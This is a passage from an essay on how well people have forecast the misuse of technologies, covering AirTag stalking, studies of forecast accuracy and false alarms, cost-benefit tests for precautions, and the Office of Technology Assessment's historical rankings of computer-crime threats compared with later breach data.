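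These safeguards suited victims who had an iPhone and didn't live with their stalker. People with Android phones got no automatic warning. If the stalker lived with the victim, the three-day clock restarted every time the two were at home together, so the AirTag might never make its noise. In May 2021, about two weeks after the launch, Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, and Eva Galperin, who helps stalking victims at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in *Wired* that AirTags were a gift to stalkers.

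In April 2022 the news site *Motherboard* reported on eight months of records from eight American police departments. Of 150 reports that mentioned AirTags, 50 came from women whose phones had warned them about a tracker they didn't own. Half of those women could name a man they suspected, such as a former partner or a boss. The count probably leaves out many victims, because a woman whose phone gave no warning had no reason to call the police.

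Apple changed the product in stages. In June 2021 it cut the three-day delay to between 8 and 24 hours. In December it released an Android app, but users had to open it and run a scan themselves. In February 2022 it said it would warn new owners that tracking people without their consent is a crime in many places, and that police could ask Apple who owned a tag. Automatic warnings for both iPhones and Android phones arrived in May 2024, after Apple and Google had agreed on a common standard. The National Network to End Domestic Violence had campaigned for such a standard.

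By 2021, police had been arresting people for stalking with trackers for almost 20 years, so it was easy to predict that someone would misuse an AirTag, and Apple itself had done so. Victims' advocates knew, more specifically, that the stalker often lives with the victim. It took three years to build a product that accounted for this and for the many victims who don't own an iPhone.

### What testers and advocates miss

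Security testers issue many warnings, and most are not borne out. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2019), Jay Jacobs and colleagues counted about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had used about 5.5% of them. If each published flaw counts as a warning, the warnings had a precision of 5.5%, compared with 84% in Project 2020's assessment of itself. The comparison is harsh on the testers, because software companies repaired many of the flaws before anyone could use them, and some attacks leave no trace. Even so, an official who receives 76,000 warnings needs a way to identify the 4,200 or so that warrant concern.

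Testers have a reason to report flaws that look trivial. In Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, the computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Schneier that a clever attacker can often combine several harmless failures into a dangerous one. That is true, but it makes it harder to sort serious flaws from trivial ones, because testers can use it to justify keeping every flaw on the list.

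In 1972, Anderson's panel questioned the value of the Air Force's "tiger teams", an early name for red teams. These are groups asked to attack a system so that its owner learns the weaknesses first. Every known tiger team had succeeded, but Anderson wrote that the results depended on who was on the team and that a failed attack would not show that a system was secure. A successful attack shows that an attack is possible, but not whether any criminal will find it worth the trouble.

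Testers also tend to prefer ingenious attacks to easy ones. The self-copying compiler flaw has fascinated programmers since 1984 but accounts for very little real crime. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Valsorda looked for the root cause of each case he could find. According to Willison's summary of the survey, five of the 18 incidents began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Karger and Schell were right that attackers would reach victims through trusted software, but many of the attackers got in by sending the supplier a convincing email.

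Advocates hear about crude methods that testers overlook, but only from people who know something is wrong and ask for help. A woman who never finds a hidden tracker does not call a shelter about it. Shelters also could not have warned anyone about the SolarWinds hack.

The institutions also overlap. Karger and Schell were Air Force officers who had both worked on developing Multics at MIT, and the GPS study came from a government department, so by employer, two of the three technical warnings belong to official bodies. Builders can claim part of the credit for the third because Yung worked for IBM. OTA's study of the power grid also started from weak points.

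People who hold this view can accept all that, since they care about the attacker's standpoint and not the employer. But the claim then risks becoming impossible to refute, because anyone who foresaw a misuse must have imagined someone committing it. A stricter version would credit only people who had attacked the system or listened to its victims before they wrote. Karger and Schell, Young and Yung, and the domestic-violence network all meet that standard. The OTA staff who warned in 1981 that shops might sell their till records do not, because they had attacked nothing and reached their conclusion largely by asking what existing privacy law failed to cover.

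## The case that misuse cannot be forecast well enough to act on

A sceptic can accept that Young and Yung were right about ransomware in 1996 and Karger and Schell about tampered software in 1974. But officials who read those papers at the time could not tell them from the many warnings that came to nothing, or know whether the danger was two years away or forty. Larry Ruff made a broader version of this objection in 1970, when he told Congress that technology assessment was conceptually impossible. The sceptics need to show only that forecasts of misuse are wrong so often, or so vague, that a government does better to wait for the harm and respond quickly.

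### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the objection its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they foresee them while they can still change the technology, which seldom happens. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify any particular change. Once the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

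In Collingridge's example, car manufacturers in 1908 could easily have altered the car's design, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see those effects, other technologies and institutions had adjusted to the car, so changing it meant changing them too. People also acquire an interest in keeping things as they are, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, they obstruct control just when experience has shown which controls would be desirable.

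The American trade in personal data fits the second half of the dilemma, since the companies that profit from it have strong reasons to resist a general privacy law. But it is a poor example of the first half, because OTA described the sale of shoppers' records in 1981, when the trade was much smaller.

Misuse is harder to predict than a side effect such as car exhaust. A good enough chemist could in principle have predicted the fumes, but a crime depends on what someone decides to do, often after seeing what the defenders have done. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), separates uncertainties that better data can reduce from those that it cannot, and puts other people's responses to current conditions in the second group. Suppose a thief has four equally good ways into a payment system, and an assessor correctly predicts which one the thief will use. If the bank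 reads the report and blocks that way in, the thief will use another and the prediction will be wrong.

Collingridge did not conclude that governments should do nothing. He distinguished decisions under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their odds, from decisions under ignorance, where they don't. Under ignorance, he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo at little expense. Apple's AirTag came fairly close to meeting this standard, since within two months of the launch Apple shortened the delay before a tag separated from its owner made a noise. But automatic warnings for Android phones took more than two years, and stalkers used the tags in the meantime.

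The philosopher Croy (1996) pointed out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct requires the forecasts he had ruled out. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have set a budget for monitoring it.

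Croy also objected that ignorance comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car. The same is true of many misuses, since telephone fraud has a good deal in common with telegraph fraud. How much people can foresee therefore needs to be measured, and researchers have tried to do this by checking old forecasts.

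### How often old forecasts came true

The historian Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. The predictions covered both technological change and its effects on society. Fewer than half had come true, even by the fairly generous standard of counting those that were on their way to coming true.

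Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Misuse is one of those effects, so forecasters have to be right about both the device and what people will do with it. If they have a 60% chance of being right about the device, and then a 50% chance of being right about the crime, the whole forecast has a 30% chance of being right.

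Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to forecast accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. This counts against OTA's reliance on panels of specialists and against the claim that builders foresee misuse because they know the technology. It is easier to reconcile with Pool's finding that the best forecasters of the telephone understood both the technology and the market, because technical knowledge may help only people who also understand customers or, in the case of misuse, criminals.

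Wise also found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. It was very safe to assume that existing cybercrimes would continue over the eight years of Project 2020, but that assumption may not be safe over several decades.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a more famous set of forecasts. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people from a range of scientific fields judge the list after the century ended. Each member separately rated every forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second best.

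About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed. The figure was about 80% in computers and communication, and roughly half or less in each of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and Kahn and Wiener could project that trend forward.

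This result supports the sceptics less than Wise's does. So much modern crime uses computers and networks that foresight about them is useful, and falling prices can show when ordinary people will be able to afford the tools for a misuse. GPS tracking was rare among stalking victims in 2006, but anyone following tracker prices could have expected many more cases by the time Apple sold one for $29.

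But the 80% applies to predictions that a technology would exist and spread. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" came true whether companies used them to pay their workers or to spy on them. Some misuses also depend on inventions that can't be forecast from trends. Ransomware became a large business only after criminals had bitcoin, which a forecaster in 1996 could not have predicted from price curves.

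Forecasts that involve an opponent seem to have done worse. Albright's summary of the study lists defence among the fields where half the forecasts or fewer were correct, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence was one of the four worst-rated items on the list. An enemy can answer each improvement in missile defence with more missiles or with decoys, much as thieves can change their method when a bank improves its security. Kahn and Wiener partly expected this difficulty. They wrote that gross, long-term trends were far easier to project than "complex sequences of unique events", and they named national security among the subjects that planners could not usefully consider far in advance.

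### Confidence and vagueness

An official deciding whether to spend money needs to know how likely a harm is, and Kahn and Wiener were poor judges of likelihood. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked that claim against their second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The items on the first list were supposed to be likelier, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83%. Only 45% of the items on the first list came true. Anyone who had budgeted according to their confidence would have prepared for about twice as many innovations as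 arrived.

Muehlhauser allows for a more charitable reading, in which they agreed only that the innovations were quite likely. They also said that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations seems to do that.

Neither study shows how hard the predictions were. A forecaster who predicted 100 obvious things in 1967 would easily have scored higher than Kahn and Wiener. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Muehlhauser found that most forecasts of ten years or more were too vague to judge, gave no probabilities and had no simple method to serve as a comparison. One forecast, made in 1964, was for a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

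These faults also weaken the sceptics' evidence. Poor results from people who never trained in estimating probabilities, and whose forecasts nobody planned to check, do not prove that careful forecasters would do as badly, and some methods may do better than others.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a better-designed test. Experts chose between fixed answers to questions about politics and economics, so he knew how well random guesses would score. In results he published in 2005, the experts' accuracy declined towards that level on questions about five years ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that the decline was smaller than people often suppose. Tetlock has said there is no evidence that such forecasters can predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits.

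Misuse probably has more in common with politics than with the price of computers, because it depends on what particular people decide to do. If so, forecasters have to choose between accuracy and detail. The forecast "Criminals will use the new network to steal" is almost certain to be right, because criminals' aims change very little, but a bank can't use it to decide what to fix. A bank could learn much more from "Criminals will lock files with public-key encryption and sell the key", but forecasts that specific are usually wrong. Young and Yung made one that was right, though sceptics reply that someone was bound to, and that correct forecasts are more likely to be remembered than wrong ones.

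### Alarms that faded

False alarms waste money and make people less willing to heed the next warning. The psychologist Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that societies raise them repeatedly, and her examples begin with radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Many parents today would be glad to find a child listening to a radio play, but in 1941 Mary Preston, a paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She wrote that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink".

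Comic books came next. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote that they contributed to many children's "maladjustments", and his work helped bring in restrictions on what comics could contain. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television and then video games.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle. Adults become worried about a new technology that takes up children's time. Politicians adopt the worry, which brings them good publicity, and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start again with the questions that others asked about the last one. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that. Age may partly explain the cycle. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people are less inclined to believe a technology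 corrupts the young if they have experience of it themselves. Lawmakers seldom grew up with the newest technology.

Sceptics conclude that public alarm is almost no help in judging whether a technology is dangerous. If people are as likely to panic about a harmless technology as about a harmful one, a panic should not change an official's estimate of the danger.

Orben's evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The fears she describes were about what a medium would do to its own audience, such as the effect of radio on children, not about people using it to attack others. She writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases and that people moved on to the next technology. A fear may still have been correct even though people stopped talking about it. The specific warnings about misuse did not begin as popular panics either, and Young and Yung had trouble getting anyone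 to worry.

Predictions of deliberate misuse have failed in a different way, usually by misjudging the scale of acts they correctly foresaw. Spam and network attacks both occurred, but neither was as destructive as Tony Rutkowski and most of the experts in the Pew survey had expected. Some forecasts of AI misuse have also overestimated its scale. These errors matter a great deal to anyone setting a budget, because a catastrophe warrants far more spending than a nuisance.

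### How many false alarms were false

For its first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions that later proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. For a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, most of them from a handful of works critical of regulation, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

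A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases, or about 4.5%, qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
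| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than officials feared.

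The count shows that critics' lists of unfounded scares are unreliable, since nearly a third of the supposed scares were real dangers. The 4.5% rate of false alarms cannot be applied to warnings in general, however, because the 88 cases were a collection of disputed ones, not a random sample of all warnings. The definition also keeps the rate low by counting a false alarm only if a government regulated the supposed hazard. The fear that coffee caused pancreatic cancer was false, but it does not count because no government regulated coffee. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise from four to 15, or 27% of the 56 cases that remain after excluding the 32 undecided ones. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

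All 88 cases concern hazards to health, crops or the environment, and none depends on a criminal's choice. Scientists can feed saccharin to animals and eventually agree that it does not harm people as they had feared, but no experiment can establish with high confidence that thieves will never try a particular fraud. Under the same definition, nearly every failed warning about misuse would be classed as undecided, and almost none would count as false alarms, however bad the forecasts were. The study is good evidence against dismissing warnings in general, but weak evidence that warnings about misuse are reliable.

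### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A warning does not have to be probable to justify a precaution. The usual test compares the cost of the precaution with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

expected saving = chance of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented

The swine flu case shows how the test works. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the loss from a pandemic like the one in 1968, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic exceeded 6.9%. For one like the 1957 pandemic, the threshold was 3.9%.

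The pandemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among them than among the unvaccinated. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Including lawsuits, the programme cost around $225 million, which would have raised the thresholds to about 11.5% and 6.4% even without putting a price on the deaths. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew in 1976, because every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which was the kind of decision Collingridge recommended. This could have spared the Guillain-Barré patients, but officials thought that distributing the vaccine after an outbreak began would take too long.

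The same test can justify acting on warnings about misuse that mostly turn out to be wrong. Suppose a country's banks receive warnings of 20 different frauds. Each has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $40 million. A precaution against any one of them costs $1 million and would prevent 80% of the loss:

expected saving per warning = 0.05 × $40 million × 0.8 = $1.6 million

The banks should act on all 20 predicted frauds, spending $20 million to save an expected $32 million, even though on average 19 of the frauds will never happen. That precision of 5% is close to the 5.5% that Jacobs and colleagues found for published software flaws. The banks only need to know whether the probability of fraud is above the break-even point of 3.1%.

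The sceptics have two good answers. First, criminals adapt. If blocking one fraud sends half of the stolen money into another, each precaution saves only $0.8 million, less than it costs the banks. Second, nobody knows whether the chance of a new kind of fraud is 5% or 1%, and forecasters as overconfident as Kahn and Wiener would not notice the difference. At 1%, the precaution saves $320,000, less than a third of its cost.

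Anyone weighing a precaution must also count the good uses it would prevent. Orben objects to strict precaution partly because people who concentrate on a technology's harms tend to forget its benefits. Young and Yung's warning came with two remedies that differed greatly in this respect. Regular backups were cheap in 1996 and also protected companies against fires and broken disks, so they were worth having even if nobody ever wrote the hostile program. Tighter control over which programs could use encryption would have hindered people who used it to protect their bank details and private messages. To justify that, a government would have needed to be far surer that the extortionists were coming.

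## Whether assessors ranked the right threats: computer crime

Companies and governments can rarely afford every worthwhile precaution, so they need to know which misuses matter most. Admirers of the old assessments credit assessors with naming misuses that later became serious. Critics reply that officials spend nothing on the danger at the bottom of a list, so naming it there is hardly better than leaving it out.

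Computer crime is a good test of this disagreement because official bodies studied it repeatedly. OTA covered it in 1981, 1986, 1987 and 1994, and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, published a report on it in 1991. During those years, break-ins by outsiders grew from a nuisance into a serious threat.

### Less than two pages in 1981

In its 1981 overview of computer systems, the Office of Technology Assessment listed computer crime among four subjects that were important "although not analyzed in great detail". The staff gave it less than two pages. They wrote mostly about legal questions, such as whether copying information counts as theft, and devoted a good part of the discussion to hobbyists who decoded pay-television signals without paying.

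A separate chapter on security lists ten threats, including extortion, sabotage, corporate espionage, system failures and natural hazards, but does not rank them. OTA deserves some credit for including extortion, which the police and security companies behind Project 2020 left out 32 years later. But OTA gave it only one word and did not explain how an extortionist would work. OTA's first example of a natural hazard was a volcanic eruption, and the list gave a hospital manager no reason to prepare for extortion first.

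OTA also expected computers' basic software to become harder to break into, because designers would make security a main goal. It expected large networks to be harder to protect than single machines, since a failure at any point could expose the whole system. It was right about networks but too hopeful about software, where researchers still find thousands of flaws every year.

### Insiders and "overblown" hackers

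By 1986 hackers were famous. In the 1983 film *WarGames* a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war from his bedroom, and that summer the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center. Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in October 1984.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986) was much calmer. In the chapter *Computer Crime*, the staff wrote that there was no question that "the significance of teenaged hackers has been overblown". They had looked closely at many of the incidents and found that the hackers had done little damage or would have been kept out by simple safeguards, such as a modem that hung up on callers and rang them back at an approved number.

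OTA reported that nearly all security experts thought outside break-ins mattered far less than abuse by authorised users. But it added that some hacking was becoming more serious, with reports that organised crime was involved, and that outside threats might grow as telecommunications linked more computers.

The chapter on security gives an order of importance. OTA adapted it from a 1984 paper by Robert Courtney, a security consultant, and Mary Anne Todd:

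1. mistakes, such as typing errors
2. dishonest employees who want money
3. fires, floods and other losses of computing power
4. disgruntled employees who do damage
5. outsiders

Courtney believed this was the order of economic loss. OTA noted in a footnote that others would rank the threats differently. Military specialists often worried more about outsiders, because military staff had usually passed stricter security checks than civilian staff, and the people trying to steal military secrets were much more skilled than ordinary thieves.

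### How good the evidence was

OTA reasonably called the available figures an "impressionistic sketch". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had surveyed 5,127 banks and 1,232 insurance companies. Only 2% of the banks and 3% of the insurers reported any fraud involving their data processing, and clerks and middle managers had committed most of it. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services had studied 46 people who used computers to defraud federal programs. They were generally young, well-regarded employees who had kept the fraud going for about six months.

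Courtney had the largest collection, with 1,406 cases and an average loss of $500,000. Victims had reported only 11% of these cases to the authorities, and 18% of the reported cases, or about 28, ended in a conviction. He kept the details secret to protect his clients, so nobody else could check the figures.

These sources would probably have pointed to insiders regardless of who committed most computer crime. The accountants asked about fraud in a company's own data processing, where the most common scheme at banks was to move customers' money into the thief's account. The inspector general could study only people who had been caught. An auditor may notice a gap in the accounts when an employee steals money, but it is harder to notice that an outsider has copied a file, because the original is still there.

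Many agencies had little chance of noticing an intruder. Among those that answered OTA's survey and held sensitive information, about 40% used no software to record what users did, or no restrictions on telephone access, on any of the systems that held it. Only 25 of 130 had a procedure for tracking computer crime.

OTA recognised part of this problem and proposed that professional criminologists run a large study that kept victims anonymous. The Justice Department's statistics bureau eventually ran a broadly similar national survey. Nearly 8,000 businesses responded to it, and it covered crimes committed in 2005, 19 years after OTA's proposal.

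### The alarm in Congress in 1984

Some witnesses had given Congress a more frightening picture. On September 24, 1984, Joseph Tompkins presented the results of an American Bar Association survey to a House subcommittee. Of 283 organisations, 72 reported verifiable losses from computer crime in the previous year. Four put their losses at between $10 million and $50 million, and one at between $100 million and $500 million. The losses of those five alone total between $140 million and $700 million.

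At a hearing of the same subcommittee that day, Richard Kusserow, the inspector general who had studied the 46 offenders, said that nobody yet knew the scope of the problem in government. OTA agreed with him. It called the bar association's larger figures "staggering" but pointed out that nobody could verify them because the replies were anonymous.

Ron Wyden, then an Oregon congressman, worried more specifically about medical records. After the break-in at Sloan-Kettering, he proposed making it a federal crime to enter them over a telephone line without permission. He testified for the idea in August 1984, 40 years before the Change Healthcare theft. OTA responded that nobody had closely studied how common or serious such threats were.

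Wyden was right about the target, but neither he nor Tompkins had better evidence than OTA about who was committing most computer crime. The bar association's figures measured the losses reported by the companies and government agencies it surveyed, and even a large total could not be used to tell whether employees or outsiders were responsible. OTA was right to doubt the totals, but the same doubts applied to Courtney's cases, which it relied on for its ranking.

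### The 1987 forecast and the worm

In October 1987 OTA published a report on the security of communications. Its chapter *The Vulnerabilities of Electronic Information Systems* again described misuse by authorised users as the greater concern for many organisations. The evidence included a survey in which security professionals ranked seven threats to computers. Unauthorised use by employees came first, outsiders came sixth, below fire, and vandalism came last.

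But OTA also made a clearer forecast than it had in 1986. It wrote that long-distance computer abuse would probably keep growing and would involve more serious adversaries, including technically skilled criminals and organised crime. OTA specified the actors, the means and the direction of change, but not the date or scale.

Thirteen months later, on November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 22-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet. It entered through flaws in common software, guessed weak passwords, and moved between machines configured to trust one another. Each copy checked whether another was already running, but one time in seven it kept running anyway. Morris had added this rule so that administrators could not stop the worm by faking a reply that a copy was already running. He set the rate far too high, and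 so many copies built up that computers slowed to a halt. By a common estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet.

His father, also called Robert Morris, was a security expert at Bell Laboratories who had taken part in OTA's workshop for the 1986 report. In 1983 he had told a House subcommittee that it was nonsense to think American children could outwit the best security specialists of large companies and the armed forces.

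The worm is weak evidence against the 1986 ranking, although a young experimenter had done what OTA thought young experimenters seldom did. Estimates of its cost ran from $100,000 to $10 million, at most a seventh of what American banks lost to fraud at cash machines in 1983 alone. A Justice Department estimate that OTA cited put those losses at $70 million to $100 million.

The worm did show how much damage one outsider could do. Morris unintentionally disabled thousands of computers at hundreds of institutions, whereas a dishonest clerk can rob one employer. If OTA had ranked threats by the worst plausible case instead of the usual loss, outsiders would have deserved a much higher rank.

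### *Computers at Risk* and the report of 1994

Courtney had put mistakes first, but the opening of the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists poor design, accident and, "perhaps most alarmingly", deliberate attack. The committee conceded that nobody could know how much thieves had already stolen by computer. It considered the country "remarkably lucky" so far, which implies that past losses were a poor guide to future ones.

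The committee also wrote that "the modern thief can steal more with a computer than with a gun". This has held up very well, since no armed robbery has taken nearly as much as the cryptocurrency theft from Bybit. Its next prediction, that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb, has not held up well. Terrorists have since killed thousands of people with explosives and hijacked aircraft, but none has done comparable harm through a computer. The costliest destructive program so far, NotPetya in 2017, was the work of Russian military intelligence.

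The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) last addressed computer crime in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). The report did not focus on computer crime as such, and OTA left financial crime to a forthcoming study of money laundering. The report's list of threats still begins with human error and insiders, and puts break-ins by outsiders at "a small but growing number". A note cites a 1992 United Nations report that attributed 65% of security losses to human error, 19% to dishonest or disgruntled employees and 3% to outsiders.

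The same OTA report contains strong evidence that these proportions were about to change. Hackers entered computers at 34 Defense Department sites between April 1990 and May 1991. In 1994 intruders used hidden programs called sniffers to capture passwords as people logged in, and by one estimate collected a million or more. The number of internet users was doubling every year. If losses to outsiders had also doubled every year while losses to employees stayed level, the outsiders' figure would have risen from 3 to 24 in three years, passing the employees' 19.

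The United Nations figures could not show such a trend because they came from an analysis conducted over 12 years. An average for the whole period gives the early years, when there was less crime, as much weight as the most recent ones. OTA quoted the average alongside the word "growing" but did not estimate the rate of growth.

### Who attacks computers now

On at least one measure, the order reversed in the late 1990s. In a 2001 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 70% of respondents called their internet connection a frequent point of attack, and 31% said the same of their internal systems. The internet had ranked higher every year since 1998, which was four years after OTA's last report and 12 years after OTA called the threat from teenage hackers overblown.

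The American telephone company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. In the 2024 edition, outsiders caused 65% of breaches and insiders caused 35%. Almost three-quarters of the insider cases were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, so malicious employees caused fewer than one breach in ten. In the 2025 edition, 44% of breaches involved ransomware.

These figures count breaches rather than the damage they cause, and a single theft by a trusted engineer can cost more than a hundred small break-ins. Insiders and outsiders are also hard to separate, because outsiders often enter with a stolen password or trick an employee into helping them. OTA anticipated some of this difficulty in 1994, when it wrote that networks could make every user "essentially an 'insider'".

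Fraud on the public has grown even more. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $17.8 million in losses from the cases it referred to other agencies in 2001. For 2024 it received 859,532 complaints with losses of $16.6 billion, more than 900 times as much, though part of the increase is because more victims know where to complain. Investment fraud was the largest category, at about $6.6 billion. In most of these cases, a stranger deceives the victim into sending the money and doesn't need to break into anything.

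OTA's threat lists leave out fraud by strangers who use the network to find people to deceive. The lists cover dangers to an organisation's computers, which is what the congressional committees had asked about. In 1981 OTA did mention that companies might cheat their customers through computerised billing, but it did not mention fraud by strangers over the network.

| Misuse | Rank that OTA gave it | What happened | Verdict |
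|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse by employees | Leading deliberate threat in 1986 and 1987 | Under 10% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition | Probably right, then out of date |
| Break-ins by outsiders | Last of five in 1986, sixth of seven in 1987, "small but growing" in 1994 | 65% of breaches in the same edition | Too low by about 1998 |
| Extortion | One of ten unranked threats in 1981 | Ransomware in 44% of breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition | Named but never ranked |
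| Self-copying programs | Absent from the threat lists until 1994 | The worm of 1988, WannaCry in 2017 | Missed until it happened |
| Online fraud on the public | Absent from the threat lists | Most of the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI for 2024 | Missed |

### Whether the 1986 ranking was wrong

Spearman's rank correlation can compare the 1986 order with later figures. Reduced to the three human causes, OTA's order was mistakes, malicious employees, outsiders. The United Nations figures of 1992 give exactly the same order, so the correlation is 1. Verizon's figures give outsiders, mistakes, malicious employees. The gaps are then 1 for mistakes, 1 for employees and 2 for outsiders, and their squares add up to 6:

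rank correlation = 1 − 6 × 6 ÷ (3 × 8) = −0.5

The change of sign is clear enough, although three items are too few for a precise measurement and Verizon counts breaches, whereas the United Nations counted losses. The ranking was probably right for civilian offices in 1986 but had become a bad guide by the end of the century.

The perfect score may overstate OTA's accuracy, because few people collected figures of this kind and OTA kept consulting the same ones. Susan Nycum, a lawyer who studied computer crime, chaired the advisory panel in 1981 and sat on another in 1994, as did Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI advised OTA in 1981 and again for the 1986 report. Courtney, whose ranking OTA had adapted in 1986, was still supplying comments in 1994. The experts' near-unanimity is weaker evidence because there were so few of them and most had learned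 from the same cases.

How long a ranking needs to stay accurate depends on what officials use it for. By 1984 only about 10% of the government's large computers were more than six years old, so a manager who bought safeguards with a new machine in 1986 needed a ranking that would stay accurate until about 1992, and OTA's did. But it went out of date much too soon for people designing networks and writing laws, who needed a ranking that would stay accurate for decades.

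Congress does not seem to have followed the ranking. Later in 1986 it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, with several parts aimed mainly at outsiders. Prosecutors used the act to convict Morris in 1990, and they still use it against hackers. Legislators may have paid more attention to the film *WarGames* than to the experts, but their law suited the next 40 years better than one aimed at dishonest clerks would have.

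### What OTA could have measured

OTA had identified the cause of the coming change, which was that more computers were becoming reachable from outside. It could have turned this into a rough calculation:

expected outside attackers = people who can reach the computer × share who would attack it

Suppose an office has 1,000 employees and one in 500, or two people, would abuse its computer. If 10,000 outsiders can reach the machine and one in 100,000 would attack it, the expected number of outside attackers is 0.1, and the experts of 1986 are right to worry more about the staff. The expected number of outside attackers rises to two when 200,000 outsiders can reach the machine. By 1994, 20 to 30 million people could exchange messages over the internet, and at the same rate they would include at least 200 attackers.

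The rates are invented, and most attackers never try most computers. But the size of an office limits the number of its dishonest employees, while the number of possible outside attackers grows with the network. OTA had some of the figures it needed to track this growth, since its own survey found that federal agencies had gone from about 36,000 computer terminals in 1980 to 173,000 in 1985. If OTA had said that the ranking would reverse when connections passed a certain number, Congress would have had something to watch for.

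Laboratory evidence was also available. Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, described his experiments with computer viruses at the same Toronto conference where Courtney and Todd presented their ranking in September 1984. In each of five tests, a virus gave him complete control of a shared computer in under an hour. His work suggested that an attack could spread from user to user without further action by the attacker, as the worm did four years later.

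The most useful missing evidence was a test of how many break-ins went unnoticed. GAO reported the results of such a test in 1996. The Defense Department had been attacking its own computers since 1992 and had succeeded in about 24,700 of 38,000 attempts. The people running the computers detected 988 of these break-ins and reported 267, or about one in every 93 that succeeded. This ratio can't be used to scale up the United Nations' 3%, since a victim is more likely to notice a costly theft than a harmless test, but figures based on reported incidents were likely to understate what outsiders were doing. The Air Force had used similar test attacks since the early 1970s, so OTA could have suggested one in 1986 alongside its survey of victims.

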